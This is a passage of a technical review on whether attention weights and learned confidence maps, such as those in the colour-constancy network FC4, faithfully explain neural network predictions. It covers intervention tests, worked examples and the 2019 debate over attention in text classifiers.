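# Attention weights and learned confidence maps as explanations of neural network decisions

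## Two ways to build saliency into a network, and what makes an explanation faithful

Saliency weights give each part of an input a number that people read as its importance to a neural network's output. Shown as colours over a photograph, a sentence or a medical scan, they form a saliency map, or heatmap. Many methods compute the weights by analysing a network after training. Some networks instead compute them during each prediction and use them to make it. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models* (Rizzo, Conati and colleagues, 2022) calls this in-model saliency. These weights can come from an attention module or a confidence map. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain a prediction at all.

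The dispute is over whether the highlighted parts produced the answer. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs where every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was accurate on such pictures, but it labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and a heatmap computed afterwards highlighted the background. Because the experimenters had planted this shortcut, they could tell that the map was right. Usually nobody knows in advance what a network relies on, so the map can't be checked this way.

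### The two designs

A convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, slides small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers measuring how strongly some pattern occurs at each location. A layer computes several feature maps, called its channels. For example, the captioning network in *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) uses a layer with 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, so each of the 196 locations has a list of 512 numbers. Below, $h_i$ is the list at location $i$. In a text, $i$ indexes words, and in a video it may index frames.

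A network that gives one answer for a whole picture has to combine the features at different locations, a step called pooling. Global average pooling takes the mean of each channel, so every location counts equally. Saliency weights let some locations count more than others.

An attention module is a small network with its own parameters. It computes a score $e_i$ from each $h_i$, turns the scores into weights, and passes on the weighted sum:

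$$a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad z = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

The division makes the weights add up to one. Later layers compute the output from $z$. In translation and captioning, the score also depends on the current state of the part of the network that produces the sentence, so the weights change from one output word to the next. Some modules weight the features without summing them. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Spatio-temporal Attention for Video Action Recognition*, use three extra convolutional layers to compute a mask for each video frame, with a value between 0 and 1 at every location. They then multiply the features by the mask. The mask's values need not add up to one, so they can be high everywhere.

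A confidence map needs no extra module. Hu, Wang and Lin (2017) introduced the design in *FC4*, a network that estimates the colour of the light in a photograph. Its last convolutional layer has four channels. For each patch of the image, three channels hold a local prediction of the light's colour, and the fourth holds a confidence value that sets the patch's share in a weighted average. The two designs compare as follows, where $p_i$ is a local prediction and $c_i$ is its confidence.

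```
Attention module
  input → main layers → features h_i
  features h_i → separate small network → weights a_i
  sum of a_i · h_i → later layers → answer

Confidence map
  input → main layers → local predictions p_i, plus one more channel c_i
  sum of c_i · p_i → answer
```

Both designs are normally trained together with the rest of the network, on the same loss, the number that measures how wrong the output is. Descriptions often call attention "separately" learned and confidence "jointly" learned, but the separation concerns only parameters. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, say outright that their attention module is trained jointly with the rest of the network. Hu and colleagues train all four channels on the error of the final colour alone, with no labels for confidence. They also remark that they could have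 computed confidence in a separate branch of the network, but that a fourth channel was more straightforward.

Attention can require far more parameters than confidence. In FC4, the confidence channel adds one filter applied to 64 channels at a single location, which has 64 parameters plus a possible constant. The middle layer of Meng and colleagues' attention module has 3 × 3 × 1,024 × 512 parameters, or about 4.7 million. These networks perform different tasks, so the figures illustrate the two designs but don't compare them on equal terms. In the video networks of Rizzo and colleagues, who adapted that module, attention had roughly three times as many trainable parameters as confidence.

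Meng and colleagues also add penalty terms to the loss, because an unconstrained mask could take any shape and overfit. These terms favour smooth masks, a sharp contrast between mask and background, and a single peak of attention over time. The resulting heatmaps therefore look tidy partly because of the penalties, regardless of what the prediction requires.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused properties of explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model actually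 reached its prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot establish its faithfulness. Anyone who could see directly whether a heatmap matched the network's workings would not need the heatmap. Better performance by people who use the explanations does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

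Only intervention tests can count as evidence that an explanation is faithful. In these tests, the experimenter changes the weights or the input and measures the change in the output. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about relevance that can be tested by erasing parts of the input. Erasing the parts the heatmap ranks highest should change the decision, and erasing those it ranks lowest should not. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the same point about attention, that inspecting the weights without intervening cannot establish what caused the output.

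Such tests can mislead because an image with parts removed may look unlike anything in the training data, and the result can depend on what replaces those parts. Jacovi and Goldberg also think a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness is too strict, since every explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs if someone searches hard enough. They call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for a given model, task or kind of input.

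Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, show how far the two properties can separate in practice. They trained a network to sort brain tumours on MRI slices into three types, once in the ordinary way and once with an added loss term that rewards consistent heatmaps when the image is flipped or cropped. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a method that weights a layer's channels by how strongly they affect the score of a class. With the added term, the brightest point fell inside the tumour outline drawn by radiologists in 36% of cases, up from 27%, so the maps looked better to a clinician. Tests of faithfulness gave no consistent gain:

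| Test | Ordinary training | With the added term | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore pixels, most salient first | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Delete pixels, most salient first | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Remove whole regions, most salient first | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

The differences are no larger than the spread between the five splits of the data, and the study used a single random seed, so a small real effect in either direction is still possible. The better-looking maps may also be misleading, because earlier work showed that information outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour type in this dataset. A faithful map of a network that used this information would highlight healthy tissue.

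### The early case for attention as an explanation

In-model saliency seems to avoid part of this problem because the heatmap shows the same numbers that multiplied the features, so no second method is needed to produce the explanation. Proponents of attention also had striking pictures to show.

Bahdanau and colleagues built attention to improve translation, because earlier networks encoded a whole sentence as one list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. They described the weights as a further benefit, "an intuitive way to inspect" which source words mattered for each translated word. When their network translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", the third word of the phrase, as a bilingual reader would expect. Xu and colleagues made the same case for image captions. They wrote that plotting the weights over the photograph added "an extra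 layer of interpretability", and the maps agreed very strongly with human intuition. They found the maps most useful where the caption was wrong, since a map could suggest what in the picture had led to the mistake.

In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) aimed to build a model that doctors could interpret and that predicted heart failure from health records as accurately as a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. They used the records of 263,683 patients and about 14 million visits. Their model weights each visit and the variables within it, and they designed it so that its score splits exactly into contributions from every recorded diagnosis, drug and procedure.

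The evidence from translation and captioning shows that attention maps are plausible. A high weight on "Area" matches what a reader would expect, but the network could have arrived at "zone" in several ways. Choi and colleagues offer a stronger argument based on the structure of the model, though it also has gaps, which the next part of this section explains. Jacovi and Goldberg cite attention as their example of why built-in interpretability "is merely a claim" until someone tests it. Researchers have nevertheless continued to use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as one useful explanation among possible others, and supports it by removing the most-attended sentences and checking whether the predictions change.

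### Three ways in which the weights can fail

Weights are idle when the output does not depend on them. In the simplest case, every location has the same features $h$. Attention weights add up to one, so the weighted sum is $h$ for any choice of weights, and the heatmap could show anything. Weights can also be nearly idle when the later layers can reach the right answer from almost any blend of the features. An experimenter can detect idle weights by replacing the learned weights with random or uniform ones and measuring how much the output changes. Rizzo and colleagues suspect that a network with enough extra parameters can become accurate while ignoring its saliency weights. They offer this as a possible reason why spatial confidence maps passed both of their tests of faithfulness while attention on its own never did.

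Misranked inputs are a subtler fault. Here the output does depend on the weights, but their size does not put the inputs in order of importance. What a location contributes depends on its features as well as its weight. Suppose two words have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the final layer turns their features into scores of 0.1 and 2.0. The contributions are then 0.07 and 0.6, and the word with the smaller weight did most of the work. The formula of Choi and colleagues makes this visible. For variable $k$ in visit $j$, the contribution to the score is

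$$\omega = \alpha_j \, W(\beta_j \odot E_k)\, x_{jk}$$

where $x_{jk}$ is the recorded value, $E_k$ the list of numbers that represents the variable, $\beta_j$ the weights within the visit (⊙ multiplies entry by entry), and $W$ the final layer. The visit's own weight $\alpha_j$ is only one factor. Choi and colleagues call it straightforward to find the influential visits from the largest $\alpha_j$, yet their formula allows a visit with a large $\alpha_j$ to contribute almost nothing if the entries of $\beta_j$ are close to zero.

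Misranking does not occur everywhere. *CVTA* (2026) reports a test on a model that predicts irregular time series, trained on the PhysioNet medical data. Setting the weights of the three most-attended variables to zero and rescaling the rest raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), while doing the same to the three least-attended variables had almost no effect. This is evidence that the weights affect the predictions and do not grossly misrank the variables, but it is weaker evidence about the order of the variables in between. Some of the difference is also arithmetic, because when weights add up to one, removing large weights shifts the weighted sum more than removing small ones.

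The third fault, mixed features, is in the features rather than the weights. Earlier layers may already have copied information from elsewhere in the input into $h_i$ before a weight multiplies it. A large weight therefore shows that the features at location $i$ mattered, but not that the input there did. Bahdanau and colleagues warned of this in their early paper, writing that each of their feature lists holds information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words near position $i$. Xu and colleagues likewise noted that the areas of the photograph behind neighbouring points of their 14 × 14 grid overlap heavily. A confidence map has the problem too, since the patches in the network of Hu and colleagues overlap, but each local prediction in that network draws only on its own patch.

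Researchers call a model contextual if its layers combine information across parts of the input, and non-contextual if those layers have been replaced with ones that process each part separately. To avoid mixing visits in the features, Choi and colleagues compute each visit's features from that visit alone and use recurrent networks only to compute the weights. However, changing one diagnosis then also changes the weights on other visits, an effect that the formula for $\omega$ omits because it holds all weights fixed. Replacing the weights tests whether they affect the output, but it cannot reveal mixed features, because the output may respond strongly to a weight whose features came largely from another part of the input. Detecting mixed features requires changing the input itself or rebuilding the model without the layers that combine information across parts.

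## The confidence map in a network that estimates the colour of light

The colours in a photograph depend on both the light in the scene and the surfaces that reflect it. In each of the red, green and blue channels, the recorded value is roughly the strength of the light multiplied by the fraction of it that the surface reflects. A yellow patch with the values (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) could come from white light of (1, 1, 1) on a yellow wall that reflects (0.9, 0.8, 0.3), or from yellow light of (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) on a white wall that reflects everything. It is impossible to tell which from the patch alone. Computational colour constancy is the task of estimating the colour of the light despite this ambiguity, so that software can divide each channel by the estimate and make the white wall look white.

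Some patches of an image reveal more about the colour of the light than others. Hu and colleagues contrast a painted wall with a banana. A wall can be any colour, so a wall that looks yellow reveals little about the light. White bananas don't exist, so a banana that looks its usual yellow suggests that the light is close to white. Earlier networks that estimated the light patch by patch gave walls and bananas the same influence, usually by taking the mean or median of all the estimates. Ambiguous patches added noise to the answer and also to training, because the network had to learn a correct answer for patches that do not determine one.

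Researchers treat the estimated and true colours of the light as arrows in a space with red, green and blue axes. An arrow's length represents only brightness, so they measure the error as the angle between the arrows, in degrees. The mean angular error is the average of this angle over a set of photographs. To obtain the true colour, photographers place a chart of known colours in the scene. Hu and colleagues blacked out the chart in training and testing so that the network could not get the answer from it.

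### From patches to a single colour

FC4 starts with the early layers of AlexNet or the much smaller SqueezeNet, which other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs. Recognising an object such as a banana helps in estimating the colour of the light, but a network that recognises objects well tends to ignore the lighting, because lighting doesn't change what an object is. Hu and colleagues therefore retrained the borrowed layers at the same rate as the new ones, so that they would adapt quickly to the new task. Accuracy fell when they removed the last one or two of the borrowed AlexNet layers, perhaps because the remaining layers could no longer recognise objects well enough.

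Two new layers follow. The first looks at a 6 × 6 block of grid cells at a time and has 64 channels, and the second reduces these to the four channels of the output. At each location $i$, the network scales the three colour channels to unit length, so that the local prediction $\hat p_i$ is a pure colour direction. The confidence $c_i$ cannot be negative. The network then adds up the weighted predictions and scales the sum to unit length:

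$$p_g = \sum_i c_i\,\hat p_i, \qquad \hat p_g = \frac{p_g}{\lVert p_g \rVert}$$

The vector $\hat p_g$ is the network's final answer, so each patch contributes exactly $c_i\,\hat p_i$ to the sum. The confidences don't have to add up to one. Doubling all of them doubles the length of the sum but doesn't change its direction, so the answer stays the same. Because every $\hat p_i$ has the same length, a patch cannot gain influence through a long prediction, whereas attention weights usually multiply features of any length.

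Hu and colleagues also describe a simpler version, in which the network outputs three unrestricted numbers for each patch and sums these vectors directly. The direction of each vector is the colour estimate, and its length is the confidence. Hu, Wang and Lin (2018) explain on the page for their code that this loses nothing, because a colour of light without its brightness has only two degrees of freedom. The third can therefore act as the confidence. They found similar accuracy with both versions, and the simpler one needs no extra parameters for the confidence map.

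Removing the confidence layer in this way can leave the weighting in place without anyone noticing. *Cascading Convolutional Color Constancy* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) builds a larger system out of FC4 networks and replaces the confidence-weighted pooling with what it calls a much simpler summation of the last layer's output, "without hindering the performance". The paper describes no step that first scales each patch's output to unit length. If there was none, the network still weights its patches, and the lengths of the summed vectors form a confidence map, which the paper does not plot.

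### How the network learns its confidences

FC4 has to learn its confidences from the error of the final colour alone. Training adjusts each number in a network against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises when that number rises. The loss here is the angular error, with $\hat p^*$ as the true colour:

$$L = \frac{180}{\pi}\arccos\left(\hat p_g \cdot \hat p^*\right)$$

In the supplement to their paper, Hu and colleagues derive the gradients for a single patch. The derivation has three steps.

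1. A small change in the estimate $\hat p_i$ changes the sum $p_g$ by $c_i$ times as much. A small change in the confidence $c_i$ changes the sum along the direction $\hat p_i$.
2. Scaling the sum to unit length has the derivative $\frac{1}{\lVert p_g \rVert}\left(I - \hat p_g \hat p_g^{\top}\right)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The bracket removes the part of any change that lies along $\hat p_g$, since making the sum longer does not turn it.
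3. The loss depends only on the direction of its input. Its gradient $\partial L/\partial \hat p_g$ is therefore already at right angles to $\hat p_g$, and the bracket has nothing to remove.

Multiplying the pieces together gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat p_i} = \frac{c_i}{\lVert p_g \rVert}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat p_g}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} = \frac{1}{\lVert p_g \rVert}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat p_g}\cdot \hat p_i$$

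According to the first formula, every patch in a photograph receives a correction in the same direction, with a size proportional to the patch's confidence. A patch with a confidence near zero hardly trains the network's colour estimates, so ambiguous walls add little noise. In the second formula, the negative of $\partial L/\partial \hat p_g$ points from the current answer towards the truth. Training raises a patch's confidence if its estimate lies on that side of the current answer, and lowers it if the estimate lies on the other side.

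The two rules reinforce each other. Kinds of patch that help early in training gain confidence, so their estimates receive a larger share of the later corrections. Kinds that start badly lose confidence, and the network then learns little from them. Low confidence may therefore mean that a patch contains no information about the light, as Hu and colleagues intend, but it could also mean that the network never learned to use the information there, and the heatmap looks the same in both cases.

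### A worked example in two dimensions

With two colour channels in place of three, each estimate is just an angle. Take three patches with estimates of 40, 45 and 70 degrees and confidences of 5, 4 and 0.5. The horizontal parts of the weighted arrows add up to

$$5\cos 40° + 4\cos 45° + 0.5\cos 70° \approx 6.83$$

and the vertical parts, with sines for cosines, to about 6.51. The sum therefore points at about 43.6 degrees. With equal weights it would point at about 51.6 degrees, because the outlier at 70 would count as much as the other two. If the true angle is 42 degrees, the confidences have reduced the error from 9.6 degrees to 1.6.

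In two dimensions, the second gradient also takes a simple form. If $\theta_i$ is the angle of a patch and $\varphi$ the pooled angle, then raising the confidence turns the result at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial c_i} = \frac{\sin(\theta_i - \varphi)}{\lVert p_g \rVert}$$

The table gives this rate for each patch, along with the result when the patch is left out.

| Estimate | Confidence | Turn per unit of added confidence | Result without the patch | Change |
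|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 5 | −0.4° | 47.7° | +4.1° |
| 45° | 4 | +0.1° | 42.6° | −1.0° |
| 70° | 0.5 | +2.7° | 42.2° | −1.4° |

The patch at 45 degrees has eight times the confidence of the patch at 70 degrees, but removing the 45-degree patch changes the result less because its estimate is close to what the other patches produce without it. Removing a patch whose estimate exactly equalled the pooled angle would not change the result at all, whatever its confidence. The heatmap can therefore misrank patches by their effect on the result, even in a network this simple, where the weights multiply the predictions directly and there is no further processing after the sum.

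Agreeing patches can still be important. If a face covers a hundred patches with nearly the same estimate, leaving out any one of them changes the answer very little, but leaving out all of them might change it a great deal. Any ranking of patches by importance therefore depends on whether the experimenter removes them one at a time or in groups.

The example also shows that training can raise a patch's confidence for turning the sum in the right direction, even if the patch's own estimate is inaccurate. With the truth at 42 degrees and the answer at 43.6, the sum has to turn towards smaller angles. Training therefore lowers the confidence of the patch at 45 degrees, which is only 3 degrees off. A patch at 20 degrees would be 22 degrees off, but training would raise its confidence about six times as strongly as that of the patch at 40 degrees, because it pulls the sum harder in the needed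 direction. Training also pushes the estimate of 40 degrees even lower, away from the truth, since that too turns the sum towards smaller angles. Over thousands of photographs these effects should largely cancel out, because the same filters compute the confidence of every patch and have no information about which side of the truth a given answer will fall on. But the loss doesn't require a confident patch to have an accurate estimate.

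### How much the weighting improves accuracy

To test whether the confidences improve accuracy, Hu and colleagues trained versions of the network with other ways of pooling. One version took the plain average of the patches. Another replaced the pooling with a fully connected layer, which computes the answer from all locations at once with a separate parameter for each. Such a layer accepts only one input size, so they stretched or shrank the photographs to fit. They tested the versions on the reprocessed Color Checker dataset of 568 photographs, with each third serving in turn as the test set. Errors are in degrees, and the last column gives the average error for the quarter of the photographs with the largest errors.

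| Base network | Pooling | Photographs | Mean error | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | fully connected | resized | 1.84 | 4.20 |
| SqueezeNet | average | original shape | 1.81 | 4.13 |
| SqueezeNet | confidence-weighted | original shape | 1.65 | 3.78 |
| AlexNet | fully connected | resized | 1.91 | 4.62 |
| AlexNet | average | resized | 1.96 | 4.66 |
| AlexNet | confidence-weighted | resized | 1.89 | 4.44 |
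| AlexNet | average | original shape | 1.91 | 4.44 |
| AlexNet | confidence-weighted | original shape | 1.77 | 4.29 |

Weighting lowered the mean error by 0.16 degrees with SqueezeNet and 0.14 degrees with AlexNet, compared with plain averaging on photographs of the original shape. Extra capacity is unlikely to be the cause because the confidence channel has so few parameters. The comparison with the fully connected layer is harder to interpret because resizing distorts the photographs. When all three AlexNet versions used resized photographs, the weighted version's error was only 0.02 degrees lower than the fully connected version's.

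The benefit of weighting is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Hu and colleagues call the test noise "huge" on the page for their code, and say that the error on a single photograph commonly jumps from 1 degree to 18. Spread over 568 photographs, one such jump adds 0.03 degrees to the mean, so five or six of them would erase the advantage of weighting with SqueezeNet. The usual three-way split also has no validation set, which leaves researchers to tune their settings on the test photographs. Some scenes have no single true answer, because they contain several light sources whose colours differ by as much as 10 degrees. Still, weighting beat averaging in all three like-for-like comparisons, and the released code gave a mean error of 1.63 degrees, close to the paper's 1.65.

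In 2017, FC4's mean error of 1.65 degrees was the lowest on this dataset, ahead of 1.90 for the previous leader, and it needed 0.025 seconds per photograph against 3 seconds. Two years later, Yu and colleagues chained three FC4 networks, each correcting the photograph for the next, and reached 1.35 degrees. That was still the lowest mean error on these photographs in the comparison published in *SAFE* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, August 2026). The paper lists confidence-weighted pooling among the early learning-based methods.

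Recent work has mostly moved to harder conditions, where FC4 does less well. In *GCC*, Chang, Fan and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to paint a colour chart into the photograph, then read the light from its grey squares. When trained on one dataset and tested on another from different cameras, their method had a mean error of 2.35 degrees and FC4 had 3.02. On the ordinary three-way split, FC4 remained ahead, with 1.65 against 1.91. Lee and colleagues tested scenes dominated by a single hue, which come close to the yellow wall filling the whole frame. FC4 had an error of 2.48 degrees there, and their network had 1.94. Buzzelli, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), who include several of the people behind the Color Checker data, review the benchmark itself in *On the fair use of the ColorChecker dataset for illuminant estimation* and call it the most widely used dataset for the task.

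### What the heatmaps show

Hu and colleagues found that FC4 gave high confidence to faces, richly textured surfaces, bright patches, mirror-like highlights, and objects that come in a narrow range of colours, especially grey and white ones. It gave low confidence to patches of solid colour.

Much of this list agrees with what physics and older methods would suggest. A highlight on a glossy surface is light that has bounced off without taking on the surface's colour, so it shows the colour of the light directly. A grey object also shows the light's colour, because it reflects all three channels equally. Earlier researchers had designed a colour-correction method around faces, whereas FC4 learned to give them high confidence without being instructed to. Bright patches are the basis of one of the oldest methods, which takes the brightest values in a photograph as the colour of the light, but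 they may also cause errors in a neural network's estimates. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness*, rendered artificial scenes in which the light changed only in brightness, not colour, and found that the estimates of several mainstream networks changed too.

These maps are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because an expert would find them convincing. But the network can produce a convincing map and still estimate the colour of the light poorly. Hu and colleagues print four example photographs to show the confidence map masking out noisy estimates, and two of them have errors of 4.63 and 4.76 degrees, both worse than the average for the worst quarter of the dataset. The maps are also slightly sharper on training photographs than on test photographs, which Hu and colleagues attribute to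 overfitting.

Confidence is also linked to accuracy across photographs. Hu and colleagues averaged the confidence map of each photograph, sorted the photographs by this average and divided them into five equal groups. Groups with higher average confidence had lower average error. Hu and colleagues suggest that a camera could switch to a cruder but more robust method whenever the average is low.

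This result is surprising because training does not directly reward the network for giving easy photographs higher overall confidence than hard ones. Multiplying all the confidences in a photograph by the same number leaves the colour estimate, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The most likely explanation is that the network applies the same filters to every photograph. These filters respond strongly to faces and highlights, so a photograph with many of them has both a high average confidence and an accurate colour estimate.

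The link between average confidence and error is limited evidence that the map explains the network's answer. An average over the whole map can predict the error without showing which patches produced the answer, because rearranging the confidence values within a photograph would not change the average. Predicting the error also does not require a confidence map. *Uncertainty estimation in color constancy* (Buzzelli and Bianco, 2025) defines three measures of uncertainty and applies them to five categories of colour-constancy algorithms. The measures correlated strongly with the error on two standard datasets.

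### The test that was missing

The comparison of pooling methods comes closest to a test of faithfulness, but it compares networks that were trained differently. In FC4, the confidences determine which patches the network learns from during training and which patches count at test time. A network trained with plain averaging has no confidences at either stage. Its higher error could come mostly from noisy training, in which case the finished FC4 might do nearly as well with its confidences switched off. An intervention test on the finished network would measure how much the error grows when random or equal confidences replace the learned ones.

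Equal weights would probably increase the error. Patches with low confidence received little training, so their colour estimates are probably poor, and equal weights would count them as much as the others. The effect should be largest in photographs where the estimates disagree, since the weights make no difference where they agree.

Hu and colleagues did not run such a test. Their goal was accuracy, and they offered the maps as a way to make "what the network learns" easier to understand. Rizzo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had since investigated confidence further, for accuracy or for interpretability. They then replaced the learned weights in networks that estimate the colour of light in video.

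## Attention in text classifiers: the experiments of 2019 and the dispute over them

Two years after FC4, language researchers ran the kind of test that Hu and colleagues had left out. They changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and measured how much the predictions changed. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that the predictions often barely changed. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) independently reported a similar result from removing weights. A few months later, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) disputed both the design of Jain and Wallace's tests and the conclusions they drew from them.

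### The shared set-up

The networks in these papers have the same basic parts. Each word of a text first becomes a list of numbers, its embedding. A recurrent network, in most of the experiments a type known as an LSTM, reads the embeddings in order and produces another list of numbers for each word, its hidden state. The hidden states are the features $h_t$ that the attention weights $\alpha_t$ multiply. In the bidirectional version, one pass runs forwards through the text and another runs backwards, so the hidden state of any word can contain information about the whole text. A last layer makes the prediction from the weighted sum. When there are two classes, the prediction is

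$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $\theta$ holds the parameters of the last layer and $\sigma$ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Each word therefore adds $\alpha_t s_t$ to the score.

Jain and Wallace used ten English datasets. Seven are for sorting texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews (SST and IMDB), posts about baseball and hockey (20 Newsgroups), world and business news (AG News), or hospital discharge summaries with and without a diagnosis of diabetes. The other three are for answering questions about a passage or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The texts range from single sentences to discharge summaries of about 2,000 words.

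### Three tests on finished networks

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They trained each network once in the ordinary way and altered the attention weights only afterward.

Jain and Wallace's first test compares the attention weights with two other measures. The gradient measure is the rate at which the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the output after deleting the word and running the network again. They compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. A τ of 0.4 means that they agree on 70% of pairs. Where a dataset has two classes,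 the table gives the average for one of them.

| Dataset | Recurrent network, gradient | Recurrent network, leave-one-out | Non-contextual network, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Anemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The attention weights of the non-contextual network agree much better with the gradients than those of the recurrent network. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is because a recurrent network mixes features, since any word in the text may have influenced the hidden state of any other.

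τ may understate the agreement because it counts every pair of words equally, although most words in a long text matter little and their order is mostly noise. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) instead used the Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the largest values. In ordinary LSTMs, they found correlations between attention and gradients of 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. Attention may therefore pick out many of the top words correctly and still order the rest badly. Jain and Wallace had considered this objection and pointed out that the gradient and leave-one-out measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, even though the same noise should affect that comparison too. They did not treat either measure as the ground truth.

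In the second test, they kept the hidden states of each text fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights among its words 100 times, and took the median change in the output. For many texts the change was tiny, even where one word had carried most of the weight. In a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the network put a high weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

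The third test searches for weights that differ as much as possible from the learned ones but barely change the output. For each text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights directly, without going through the attention module, while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original, or within 0.05 for questions. The distance between two sets of weights is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. The search often came close to this maximum. In the film review, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace comment that the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible".

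Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, since moving the weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words in the summary are almost conclusive and the network has to find them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) nevertheless sums up the answer to both of Jain and Wallace's questions as "No, largely they do not".

### Removing weights until the decision changes

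Serrano and Smith set a lower standard, examining only whether attention identifies the important hidden states, not whether it identifies the important words. Their networks sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some networks have two layers of attention, one over the words of each sentence and one over the sentences, and others have a single layer over all the words. They tested only the last attention layer of each trained network. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and ran the last layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training.

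They began by removing the single highest weight and, separately, a weight chosen at random. Removing the highest usually changed the output more, and where it changed the output less, the two weights tended to be close in size. Both results favour attention. But in the networks that weight sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, even though these networks typically have ten or fewer sentences to weight. Part of the reason must be redundancy. If several sentences of a question are obviously about sport, the network can lose any one of them and still choose the right topic, just as FC4 can lose one of a hundred agreeing patches on a face.

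To deal with redundancy, they removed hidden states one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with rankings by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight and by the product of gradient and weight. The attention ranking usually required fewer removals than the random ranking but more than the gradient ranking. In ten of the 16 networks whose layers mix information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it required more.

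This is because, in the two-class formula, the gradient of the score with respect to a weight $\alpha_t$ is $s_t$, which measures how strongly the hidden state supports a class. An attention heatmap omits $s_t$. As expected, the product $\alpha_t s_t$, which is the whole contribution, did best in most cases, but the gradient alone came close. The size of the weights therefore added rather little to the information in $s_t$.

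In networks with a single attention layer, which weight hundreds of words, the experimenters also often had to remove a large fraction of the words before the decision changed. Even a perfect ranking would then make a poor explanation, since nobody can take in a list of hundreds of words. The number of removals depended strongly on how far the earlier layers spread information between words. It was highest with a recurrent network, much lower with convolutions that combine only neighbouring words, and also fell sharply with no mixing at all. Without mixing, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better, but the networks were less accurate. Those with a single attention layer reached 50.2% on Amazon reviews and 72.3% on Yahoo Answers, compared with 56.6% and 75.5% for their recurrent counterparts.

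### "An" explanation or "the" explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation results of Jain and Wallace but reject, for two reasons, the conclusion drawn from the shuffled and searched-for weights. First, they argue that people use attention weights as one explanation of a prediction, not as the only possible one, so finding a second set of weights that gives the same output doesn't make the first set false. Even if a network's last layer could produce the same answer in many ways, the network used one of them.

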